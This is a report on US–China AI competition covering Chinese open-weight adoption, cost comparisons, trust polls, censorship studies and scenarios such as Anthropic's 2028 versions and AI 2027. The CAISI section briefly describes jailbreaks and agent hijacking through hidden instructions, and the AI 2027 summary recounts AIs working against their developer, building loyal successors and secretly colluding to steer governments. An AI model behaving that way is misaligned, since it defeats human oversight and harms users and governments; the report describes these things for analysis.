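- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defines as spending at least $5,000 on computing.
- Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its main coding model on one from Moonshot.

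Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer. Chinese companies can therefore gain a large share of users without earning much of the money. The chairmen call the three cases illustrative, and we can't tell from them how common the practice is.

The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure, and from federal systems and federal contract work except under narrow waivers. They would also require an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and start a programme to build American open-weight models, according to Smalley (2026), *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. A ban would be hard to enforce without such a list, because anyone can adapt a model and rename it. Most of the open-weight models with more than 100 billion parameters that Americans published in the first seven months of 2026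 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei and ZTE network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models are usually much easier to replace than network equipment. DoorDash told the committees that it could switch most of its uses to another model almost immediately, although replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months.

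A company that stopped using Chinese models would still need a replacement. In the latest ranking the committees consulted, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* lists Meta's Muse Glimmer, Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling as American alternatives. It also reports that the Trump administration was considering a milder measure, requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

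### Why users choose one model over another

Even the two chairmen accept that companies have good commercial reasons to use Chinese models. In a July letter to DoorDash, they cited the models' competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation (House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026)).

List prices can differ more than tenfold. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.2, and Anthropic charged $50 for Claude Fable 5, yet the Chinese model did better on a test of web page design. 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026) takes these figures from a Hugging Face report, according to which open models cost about a tenth as much as closed ones for some uses.

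The price of a finished task depends on the price per token, how many tokens the model uses and how often it fails. A model with a tenth of the price per token that needs five times as many tokens costs half as much per task. If it also fails half the time and has to start again, it saves nothing. Some Chinese models cost more per task than American ones. Artificial Analysis found that Kimi K3 cost more to run on office work than Claude Opus 4.8.

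Many companies use more than one AI model, sending easy tasks to a cheap one and hard tasks to an expensive one. In June 2026, UBS analysts reportedly found that about 60 percent of companies had limited their AI spending in some way, and that such routing had become a main way to save money. The same product may therefore run on both American and Chinese models, which helps explain how Chinese developers can lead in tokens while American developers lead in revenue.

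Some customers want to run a model on their own machines so they can customise it and keep confidential data in-house, though only the smaller models are easy to run this way. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that a technology company shouldn't rely on a black box it can't control for its core abilities. He has a commercial interest in that view, but a hospital or a bank might well agree with him.

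Language also affects which model developers choose. A developer who has a model's weights can train it further on a language it handles badly, as McGill-NLP did with Qwen and 20 African languages. AI Singapore, a government programme, moved its model for Southeast Asian languages from Meta's Llama to Qwen in late 2025.

Users can also switch models easily. On OpenRouter, a programmer can often do so by changing one name in the code. Tencent's Hy4 Flash was in fourth place in the week to 22 November, although it had only just launched. Chinese developers could lose their lead just as easily. That week, traffic to the American models in the top nine rose almost 30 percent, while traffic to the Chinese ones fell 6.7 percent.

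### One company's choice

An insurance company might want AI to process 500,000 claims a month, each taking 20,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so processing a claim would cost 20 cents, or $100,000 a month for all of them.

The company could instead run Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own server. The model's 1.56 terabytes of weights fit into the memory of eight Nvidia B300 chips, about 2.3 terabytes in total. Suppose the server and the staff who maintain it cost $40,000 a month. That cost stays the same however many claims the company processes, so Claude would be cheaper below 200,000 claims a month.

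Suppose that Claude gets 3 percent of the claims wrong and Kimi 5 percent, and that having a person redo each wrong claim costs $6. Suppose also that there is a 10 percent chance each year of a 19-day interruption like the one in June. During the interruption, staff would have to process every claim by hand, at a cost of $100,000 a day.

| Monthly cost | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3.1 Pro on the company's server |
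|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $100,000 | $40,000 |
| Redoing mistakes | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| Expected cost of a cut-off | $16,000 | $0 |
| Total | $206,000 | $190,000 |

Only Anthropic's prices, the model's size and the 19 days are real figures, and the answer changes easily. If a mistake cost $20 because it led to a lawsuit, Claude would be about $124,000 a month cheaper. If Kimi made only one percentage point more mistakes than Claude, Kimi's advantage would grow to $46,000.

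The company could also buy from Anthropic and keep a tested copy of Kimi in reserve. If it could switch within a day, the expected cost of a cut-off would fall from $16,000 a month to less than $1,000, and the two options would cost almost the same. So a downloaded model can protect a company that rarely uses it. But the company would have to find a server quickly, perhaps while thousands of other customers were looking for one too.

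Kimi also carries a cut-off risk. If the company does federal work, the House chairmen's proposal might require it to replace the model, and moving an embedded use like claims processing could take months.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Moonshot can't withdraw Kimi K3.1 Pro the way Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June. It could delete its own copy or put a stricter licence on the next version, but thousands of other people would still have the file and could pass it on. Courts might punish some of them for sharing it, but they couldn't erase every copy.

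Whoever wins the race can refuse to sell its models, but people with suitable hardware will keep the abilities of the best open-weight models released so far. Those models also limit how much a monopolist can charge. Suppose the leader's model would add $10 million to a company's output and a free model would add $8 million, with equal running costs. The company would pay at most $2 million for the leader's model, so the monopolist couldn't take most of the $10 million.

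Open models that have already been released stay at the same level of capability while frontier models improve. If capability doubled every six months and open releases stopped today, the leader's advantage over the open models would grow by a factor of 16 in two years. The old models might still answer customers' questions well but be much less useful against a rival's newest cyberweapons. Other developers could keep improving the open models, but they would need chips and skilled people.

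Users of downloaded models still need chips and updates. A country that could no longer buy chips could use the ones it had until they wore out, but it couldn't serve more people. A downloaded model doesn't learn about new events or security flaws until somebody trains it further. Getting newer versions depends on the developer and, increasingly, on Beijing.

China has had good reasons to allow open releases. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to better models, which attract more users. Open release also suits a country short of chips, because users run the models on their own. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect Beijing to let companies release basic models freely, review frontier models for security and keep the most sensitive ones within China. In a July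 speech in Shanghai, Xi Jinping urged his audience to encourage open-source AI but also warned about the technology's rapid advance.

The developers may also want more money. The House Homeland Security Committee says leading Chinese companies lose heavily on their low prices and rely on state support. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement. If Chinese developers had enough chips to serve foreign customers themselves, they would have less reason to give their best models away. American chip controls may therefore have helped to keep those models free.

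### Governments as customers

The US and Chinese governments both want other governments to adopt their countries' AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the US government helps the most promising proposals get federal financing. China relies more on free models, cheap cloud services and diplomacy. Its State Council has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", and in July 2025 the Chinese government proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai.

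A government that buys the American package gets the best chips and models, but the US government can withhold the next delivery or order another cut-off. A government that downloads Chinese weights can keep them permanently, but it still has to find chips, and China has few to spare. A government can also run Chinese models in data centres that use American chips, as Airbnb does.

Some governments want a model of their own. It would answer to their law, handle their languages well and train local engineers, and no foreign official could switch it off. It would also help them negotiate, since a supplier has less power over a customer with an alternative. But a frontier model is expensive and falls behind within months, so the government has to keep paying. Most would also train it on American chips. How strong the case is depends on what each place already has:

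- Europe has Mistral, an established developer, but few people outside its own customers build on its work. European models were the basis for 58 percent of new adaptations on Hugging Face in January 2024 and 4 percent in February 2026, Lambert and Brand found. Mistral's models were the choice in 0.8 percent of the 2026 papers that used a single family. These counts miss companies that buy from Mistral directly, perhaps because it is European.
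- India has hundreds of millions of people whose languages foreign developers have often served poorly, and enough engineers to do something about it. In 2025 the government chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national model and gave it access to 4,096 Nvidia chips. The model would protect India from a cut-off of foreign models, but not of chips.
- The Gulf states have money and energy but depend on Washington for permission to import the best chips. Researchers in Abu Dhabi built K2 Think, a 2025 reasoning model, on top of Qwen. That was much cheaper than starting from nothing, and Alibaba can't take the weights back.
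- South Korea has been running a contest between companies to build a national model. In January 2026 the government dropped Naver Cloud, one of the favourites, because its entry contained a component from Qwen. The rule makes sense if the aim is to learn how to build every part, but less if the aim is to have a good model that nobody can withdraw. South Korea also has something most countries lack. Samsung and SK Hynix make much of the memory that AI chips need, so a country that cut South Korea off would be putting its own supplies at risk.

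Governments that mainly fear losing access to AI can store copies of the best open-weight models, test them on essential work such as hospital records and tax returns, and keep enough chips at home to run them. This is cheaper than training a frontier model. In an emergency, these governments would have to use slightly older AI, but hospitals and tax offices could keep working.

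## Surveys, experiments and tests on trust in national models

A national model is one that people associate with the country whose laws and government its developer answers to. If people preferred models from home or from friendly countries even when those models were weaker, developers that fell behind would keep some customers, and a leader would find it harder to take the whole market. Polls show that people trust some countries much more than others on AI. But most polls are about governments rather than models, and many people use models they say they distrust.

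### Polls about governments

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the European Union, the United States, China and their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. Pew counted "a lot" and "some" as trust, and "not too much" and none as distrust. It interviewed 28,333 adults outside the United States between January and April, according to Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025).

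Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) reports that a median of 53 percent of adults across the countries surveyed trusted the EU to regulate AI use, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Slightly more, a median of 55 percent, trusted their own country to do so, according to Poushter, Fagan and Corichi's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* (2025). Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* shows that trust in one's own country ranged from 89 percent in India to 22 percent in Greece.

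A median across countries gives Greece the same weight as India, and ten of the 25 countries were European. But the EU's median outside the EU was still 48 percent, so its score did not depend only on trust from its own members. Trust in the United States and China varied much more between countries. At least six in ten adults in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States, while people in most European countries broadly distrusted it. More adults trusted China than distrusted it in Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, but only 13 percent of Americans and 7 percent of Japanese trusted it.

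These answers probably reflect what people think of each country more than what they know about its AI rules. In Turkey, 57 percent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12 percent of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, 53 percent of people on the political right trusted the United States to do so, compared with 15 percent on the left. Trust also varied by age in Spain, where 54 percent of adults under 35 trusted China on AI, compared with 21 percent of those aged 50 and over.

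Pew asked again between February and June 2026, interviewing more than 50,000 people in 37 countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes widespread pessimism about jobs and inequality. China was more trusted to regulate AI than both the United States and the EU in 12 countries and territories, according to CGTN's *China leads US and EU in trust to regulate AI* (2026). CGTN is a Chinese state broadcaster, and its headline omits that China did not lead in the other 25. The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026) lists Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem among the places where China led. None of these were in the 2025 survey, so China's better result comes at least partly from asking different people.

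Some of the change may still be real. Pew Research Center's *People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (2026) also found more confidence in Xi Jinping than in Donald Trump. If trust in a country on AI follows opinion of that country, it could shift a lot after an election without any change in the models.

People in small countries without a frontier AI developer may trust their own institutions most. In Singapore, 81 percent of people trust their government to regulate AI, compared with an average of 54 percent worldwide and 31 percent in the United States, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Pew found 44 percent for Americans, so the question wording, sample or date can evidently change the result by more than ten points. A national online survey in RSIS's *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025) found that Singaporeans trusted their government,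 universities and military on AI but had little confidence in the United States or China.

### Polls about models

The London consultancy Public First polled more than 18,000 people about their trust in AI models and published the results in June 2026. The poll covered eight advanced and seven emerging economies, listed in GZERO Media (2026), but not China. People trusted models from their own country most, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Among foreign models, Japan's had a net trust score (the percentage who trust them minus the percentage who don't) of +22, America's +16 and China's −8, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust*.

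Japan ranked first, although none of the sixteen developers that Artificial Analysis compares with Fable 5.2 is Japanese. Few respondents outside Japan can have used a Japanese model, so they were presumably rating the country itself, or perhaps its other products, such as cars and cameras.

In 11 of the 15 countries, respondents put China ahead of the United States in AI, although every model at the frontier of Epoch's index since 2023 has been American. The Next Web describes "a clear majority" in each of the 11, but the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce gives only "at least 40%" for Canada, Britain and France. That figure might mean only that more people named China than named the United States.

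Trust in particular brands depends partly on whether people have heard of them. In the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, an average of 29 percent of respondents said they trusted ChatGPT and 18 percent said they trusted Google's Gemini. For most other brands the figure was below 10 percent, mainly because few people knew them. A new developer from any country would therefore start with a low score on a question like this.

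### Changing only the label

*Institutional Trust and the Domestic AI Advantage* (2026) surveyed people in China about ChatGPT and DeepSeek. Because the two differ in price, quality, language and fame as well as nationality, a survey like this can't isolate the effect of where a model comes from. To do that, researchers have to give people the same model labelled with different countries of origin, and very few have done so.

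The best such experiment is by Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*. In April 2026 they recruited American adults through the survey platform Prolific, matched to the population by age, sex and ethnicity. Half read about DiscoveryAI, a state-of-the-art model from a new American company. The other half read the same description of ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese company. Both groups then talked to the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers excluded people who couldn't remember the model's name or country afterwards, which left 403 participants.

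Before the conversation, participants rated the model on two kinds of trust. Their confidence that it was competent and useful (functionality trust) was the same for both labels. Their belief that it was honest and cared about its users' wellbeing (human-like trust) was 0.26 standard deviations lower for the Chinese label. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random person in the American group would give a higher rating for human-like trust than a random person in the Chinese group about 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the label made no difference.

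Each participant then debated the model for three rounds, on whether some government surveillance is necessary for national security or on whether social media makes people stupid. The model was instructed to argue against the participant's view. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants moved about 10 points towards the model's position, a change of 0.59 standard deviations. The label had no detectable effect on how far they moved. The experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of more than 0.28 standard deviations, but not a smaller one. The evidence for no difference was weaker on the surveillance question.

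Participants trusted the Chinese model's motives less but found its arguments just as convincing, although Liu and colleagues had predicted that people would resist the model. After the debate, participants also rated it about as objective as the American one. Requiring chatbots to disclose their nationality would therefore give a government little protection against foreign propaganda, at least if Americans behave outside the experiment as they did in it.

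Participants in the experiment couldn't choose a model, and that choice is the most important part of the question of who wins customers. They also paid nothing, risked no private data and had never heard of either company. A Chinese label might matter much more to somebody uploading medical records.

*How do users respond to AI fact-checkers?* used a similar design with fact-checking systems from the United States and China, but had only 139 responses. An experiment with that many responses, split into two equal groups, would miss a difference as small as the one in human-like trust about two times in three. Neither experiment measured what people would pay, and market prices can't isolate the effect of a model's country of origin, because American and Chinese models also differ in ability.

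### How models answer political questions

Users have some reason to care which country a model comes from, since Chinese law requires companies to filter content and penalises those that don't. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty and distinguishes "hard" censorship, in which a model refuses to answer, from "soft" censorship, in which it evades or deflects the question.

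*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares how ten models from the United States, China and the open-weight community respond to the same request about China, a foreign country and a fictional one. This helps distinguish censorship from ordinary caution, since a cautious model might refuse to help organise a protest anywhere. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request was about China.

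The models were more likely to refuse requests that involved mobilising people, even when the activity was peaceful and supported the government. The study links this to the Chinese state's fear of collective action, which earlier research on Chinese censorship also emphasised. But the models also refused some criticism of the government that had little to do with organising anyone. In Chinese, they were more likely to deflect a question than to refuse it openly, so a user might not notice that they had avoided it.

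*InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models on their willingness to write political content, including claims critical of China that appear in mainstream Western news and human rights documents. For ten models, compliance with requests for these claims differed by less than 10 percentage points from compliance with requests for harmless political claims. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83 percent of the requests critical of China and 70 percent of the harmless ones, which suggests that it is cautious about politics in general but does not protect Beijing. The benchmark attributes part of two Chinese developers' results to censorship. A simple count of refusals could make their models look better at resisting propaganda when they were just avoiding the subject.

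American and European models have national perspectives too, though researchers have tested these less. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy published a small comparison of how ChatGPT, France's Mistral and DeepSeek described world events. Mistral mentioned Europe and NATO far more than ChatGPT did, and warned that an emboldened Russia could destabilise Europe. The comparison is weak evidence because it rests on a handful of answers, and a model can answer the same question differently each time. A difference in emphasis is less serious than a refusal to answer, but readers may find it harder to detect.

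How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. An insurance company can process claims with a model that won't discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but a newspaper, a school or a foreign ministry would have more trouble using one.

### CAISI's security tests of DeepSeek

In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safety training), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

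According to Digital Watch's summary, *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, DeepSeek's models also repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models and were far more vulnerable to hijacking. A hijacked AI agent follows instructions that somebody has hidden in material it reads, such as an email, instead of its user's instructions.

Jailbreaks mainly endanger the victims of criminals who use them, for example to make a model write malware. A company that uses a model to summarise its own documents has little to fear from jailbreaks, since its staff aren't trying to do this. Hijacking directly threatens the company, because a hijacked agent with access to its email and passwords could hand them to an attacker.

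CAISI had an interest in the result, because it belongs to the US Commerce Department and the US government wants other countries to buy American AI. Still, a gap of 94 to 8 is too large to explain by small choices in the test. A better reason for caution is that R1-0528 dates from May 2025 and DeepSeek has since replaced it. The test also compared only one Chinese company's models with a few American ones, so it doesn't show whether Moonshot's or Alibaba's models have the same weakness, or whether DeepSeek had simply spent less on safety training than its larger American competitors.

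American safeguards fail as well, as Amazon's researchers showed with Fable 5.

### What remains after a download

People who distrust a Chinese company can use its open-weight models without sending it any data. This helps if they worry about what the company would do with their data, but it may not help if the problem is in the model itself.

Some censorship happens outside the model. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) tested DeepSeek's online service in early 2025 with 646 politically sensitive prompts, nearly all of them in Chinese. For some prompts, the service returned only the error message "Content Exists Risk". A separate filter like this doesn't come with the model's weights, so it doesn't apply when somebody runs the model on another server.

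The model's own behavior stays the same. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* found the extra refusals about China in open-weight models too. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites work by Naseh and colleagues, who found that R1's censorship persists across languages and passes to smaller models distilled from it. A company could therefore inherit Chinese political restrictions from a model that someone else had built on R1 and renamed.

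Researchers have also looked for these habits inside the models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares the internal activity of different models to find concepts that one has and another lacks. It found an internal feature associated with agreement with the Chinese government in versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The study measured the feature's effect on answers to 30 neutral questions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Xinjiang and press freedom.

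Anyone with the weights can train a model further to answer such questions, but most companies have no reason to. Airbnb, for example, would customise Qwen with conversations about bookings and refunds, which would probably leave its answers about Taiwan mostly unchanged. Further training can also weaken the refusals that make a model safe, and whoever does it may add their own slant.

| | Developer's online service | Downloaded model on the user's server | Downloaded model after further training |
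|---|---|---|---|
| Developer receives the user's data | Yes | No | No |
| Developer can cut the user off | Yes | No | No |
| Separate filter blocks some answers | Often | Only if the user adds one | Only if the user adds one |
| Political refusals learned in training | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the training targets them |
| Weakness against jailbreaks and hijacking | Depends on the model and the service's safeguards | Depends on the model and the user's safeguards | Can get better or worse |

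A download therefore removes the developer's power over the user but not the influence of the developer's training.

### Using what one distrusts

In the Public First poll, 19 percent of people outside the United States said they did not trust an American model. Most people who distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. If that held outside the United States, roughly 10 percent or more of people there were using American models they distrusted.

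Americans behave similarly towards AI in general. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) found that their trust in AI brands fell in the year to April 2026 while their use of AI rose. Jeffrey Gottfried of Pew, quoted by The Next Web, said Americans are using chatbots more and bringing AI into their homes but remain highly sceptical of it.

These people aren't necessarily inconsistent. Participants in the experiment by Liu and colleagues thought the Chinese model was as competent as the American one but trusted its motives less. Somebody who wants a spreadsheet formula can check whether it works, so competence is enough. Motives matter more when the user can't check the answer or has to reveal something private.

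Interviews in Melbourne Asia Review's *Which AI do you trust?* show Chinese users making this kind of distinction. One graduate student normally used DeepSeek to keep her data away from the US government, but switched to ChatGPT when she wanted to complain about her university, so the Chinese government wouldn't find out. She distrusted both governments, and each time chose the model from the country whose government was less able to hurt her. People like her have a strong interest in having access to models from rival countries, even if one of them is better at everything.

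Many people also don't know which model they are using. Airbnb guests who get an answer from Qwen haven't decided to trust Alibaba, and Cursor's users may not have known about Moonshot. The company chose the model in both cases, so users' stated distrust of Chinese AI can't affect that choice.

Institutions can be just as pragmatic. Singaporeans have little confidence in China on AI, yet AI Singapore switched to Alibaba's Qwen model. Because it had the model's weights on its own computers, it needed to trust Alibaba much less than a customer of an online service would.

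Distrust may have more effect through government rules than through consumers' choices. More than three-quarters of Public First's respondents said it was important to keep their data inside their own country. Few of them can arrange that themselves, but a government can require every hospital and bank to store data domestically.

If one developer had a much better model than everyone else, most people would probably use it whatever they thought of its country, as they do now with ChatGPT. Distrust alone is unlikely to keep a weak competitor in business in the consumer market. But it could lead governments to pay for one, and to keep paying when cheaper and better foreign models were available.

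## Scenarios, war games and forecasts

No country yet has AI that does most of its AI research, so nobody can observe whether such a country would leave its rivals behind. Companies, forecasters and former officials have instead imagined scenarios. These are informed guesses, most useful for showing which assumptions lead to one winner and which lead to several.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

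In May 2026 Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028, the year by which it expects AI to be transforming economies and armed forces. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and the lead is growing. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind.

The large lead reinforces itself in two ways. A lead in compute produces a lead in algorithms, as Anthropic argues in defending the chip controls. Better models also attract foreign customers, allies and scientists to the group of countries that sets the rules for AI. Chinese companies sell little outside a few autocracies, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on AI and trade.

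In the near-tie scenario, Chinese developers have kept getting American chips and copying American models. China deploys its slightly weaker models faster than the United States deploys its own, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI to a growing part of the world. China's military hackers get into more foreign infrastructure. The United States developed the technology first but has no security advantage from it.

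Three policies are supposed to determine which of these futures happens. First, Washington would stop chip smuggling, the use of offshore data centres and leaks of chipmaking equipment. Second, it would punish distillation and help developers detect it. Third, it would help American companies sell AI abroad before Chinese competitors establish themselves. The first two policies reinforce each other, because a developer needs a minimum amount of compute to distil a model effectively.

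The large lead depends on the assumption that an advantage in compute produces better models faster than rivals can copy them. If good methods leaked within weeks, the same policies might produce a lead of only a few months. Even with the large lead, China still gets each new ability eventually, so it isn't locked out. Several American companies share the frontier, so this world is unipolar among countries but not among companies.

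The paper describes four areas of competition: model capability, domestic use, sales abroad, and political stability during the economic upheaval. It sets the fourth aside, and in each scenario the other three move together, though in reality they may not. On OpenRouter in late 2026, Chinese models handled most of the text, but most of the money went to American ones. American models could be 18 months ahead while Chinese models are still widely used.

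Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers, and all three policies would help its business. It expects "an ongoing contest for advantage" and warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. Anthropic also says in the same paper that 2026 will probably turn out to have been America's "breakaway opportunity". The two claims are consistent if having a lead makes it easier to extend, because an early advantage could then last for years without any final victory.

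We can't judge the scenarios until 2028, but one observation in the paper already looks doubtful. Anthropic wrote in May that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves instead of releasing them openly. In November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then among the strongest models in the world. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that the gap in hacking ability had not widened by December, so on that measure the world still looked more like the near-tie scenario.

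### A race with two endings

The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit. The group wrote the story one period at a time until it reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. More than 100 people gave feedback.

The group also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which people play governments or companies and decide what each would do next. Such games can reveal moves the organisers had overlooked, but they are poor evidence of how likely an outcome is, because the organisers choose the starting position and the players have to guess what an AI smarter than they are would do. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this guessing to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

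The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent:

- In mid-2026 China has about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is six months behind. Beijing starts to merge the country's AI research into one project.
- In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's best model, and DeepCent puts it to work on research.
- By August 2027 AI makes algorithmic progress 25 times faster at OpenBrain and 10 times faster at DeepCent. DeepCent is two months behind and has half as much compute.
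- In September OpenBrain has a model that is better than any human at AI research. Its safety team finds signs that the model is working against the company.

DeepCent's two-month lag behind OpenBrain may equal about three years of ordinary algorithmic progress. This assumes that OpenBrain's speed-up grew steadily from tenfold in June to 25-fold two months later.

The story then splits. In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using the suspect model, which builds a successor loyal to itself. China is now three months behind and offers large concessions in return for a pause, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" By 2028 the American and Chinese AIs are pursuing their own goals, and they secretly agree not to fight each other. They persuade the two governments to replace both AIs with a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, which serves the AIs' goals and has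 no rival.

In the slowdown ending, a committee of company leaders and officials votes 6 to 4 to slow down and investigate. The US government shuts down the AI projects of five other American companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, giving it half of the world's supply. OpenBrain loses its lead while it trains safer models. It regains the lead because it has five times as much compute as DeepCent. China's AI betrays its government in a secret deal with the American AI. Around 2030 a bloodless coup topples the Communist Party, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

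Both endings have a single dominant system, but only the second has a national winner. The endings depend mostly on two assumptions. One is that research accelerates so steeply that only the two projects with the most compute matter. The other is that two AIs that don't trust each other can still make a binding agreement by building a shared successor. If neither side could verify what the successor would do, the race might end in a lasting standoff or a war.

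The race ending also challenges Anthropic's argument that talks with China about safety are most promising when the United States has a large lead. In the scenario, China is willing to make a deal because it is losing, but the United States refuses since it is ahead.

*AI 2027* is a forecast, and its creators endorse neither of its endings. In July 2026 they published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes the outcome they would prefer. In it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and check each other's compliance, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan would also spread power across more companies and countries. Several powers survive in this scenario because they agree to, and the plan depends on their ability to detect cheating.

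### Predictions that have come due

The scenario's creators have graded it twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026), published in February, found that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70 to 90 percent, according to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). The figure depends on the averaging method. In February, weighting the 15 predictions equally gave a mean of 75 percent, but seven of them were about compute.

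Speed matters less here than the predictions about who would be ahead, by how much, and what the leader would do:

| Prediction in *AI 2027* | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The leader is three to nine months ahead of other companies in late 2025 | The top American companies were zero to two months apart |
| China begins merging its AI research in mid-2026 | No sign of it by August, and several Chinese companies still compete |
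| The best Chinese company is about six months behind in mid-2026 | Four to eight months by most estimates |
| AI makes the leader's software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026 | METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI |
| In January 2027 the leader decides not to release a dangerous model | Anthropic did so in April 2026 but shared the model with about 50 organisations |

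The fourth row compares slightly different things, since METR measured the improvement of models and the scenario was about research speed. Still, the scenario has been more accurate about the pace of AI than about the structure of the competition. In the scenario, the United States has one clear leader and China has one merged project, but so far neither exists. Those conditions make a two-sided race, and then a single winner, seem natural. Governments could still create them by forcing companies to merge, as the American government does in the slowdown ending.

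The prediction about China's lag has held up well, and in August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead judged it basically right. At the time, Epoch's index suggested a gap of about four months. They thought this might be too small, because it would mean China already had a model as good as Mythos Preview, which did not seem to be the case. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, six and a half months after Mythos Preview, and it appears to match that model at hacking.

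The scenario's decisive events have not happened yet. If events move at 75 percent of the scenario's pace, an AI that could replace the leading company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. Brendan Halstead gives a 60 percent chance that it arrives by January 2030 and 80 percent by January 2035. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. When *AI 2027* appeared, its creators considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later.

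### Eight worlds from three questions

Sullivan and Feldman took a different approach in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. They don't tell a story or say which future is most likely. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or stay bounded and uneven, whether catching up will be hard or easy, and whether China is racing for the frontier or waiting to copy what others invent. Two answers to each question give eight worlds:

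| | China races | China doesn't race |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence, hard to catch up | A struggle to get there first, with lasting advantages for the winner | The United States stands alone at the top |
| Superintelligence, easy to catch up | Superintelligence spreads to many actors | A brief American lead |
| Bounded AI, hard to catch up | A long, grinding contest in innovation | A comfortable American lead |
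| Bounded AI, easy to catch up | A contest to spread AI systems abroad | AI resembles earlier technologies, and open models probably dominate |

A single lasting winner is most plausible in the top row. Even there, Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing immediately if the United States reached superintelligence alone. Washington would then have to decide whether to stop others from getting it too. Lock-out would therefore be a choice the leader made after winning, and a different government might choose differently.

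Easy copying might also reduce the number of companies that build frontier models. Investors won't pay for a training run whose results a competitor can copy within weeks, so many developers could fail. Many people would then use very similar AI, but few companies would be able to improve it.

*AI 2027* belongs in the top left corner, although the theft of the weights makes catching up easier for a while. Anthropic's scenario of a large lead requires catching up to be hard, while its scenario of a near tie requires it to be easy, and in its account American policy determines which one happens. Sullivan and Feldman agree that policy can make catching up harder or easier to some extent, for instance by tightening export controls.

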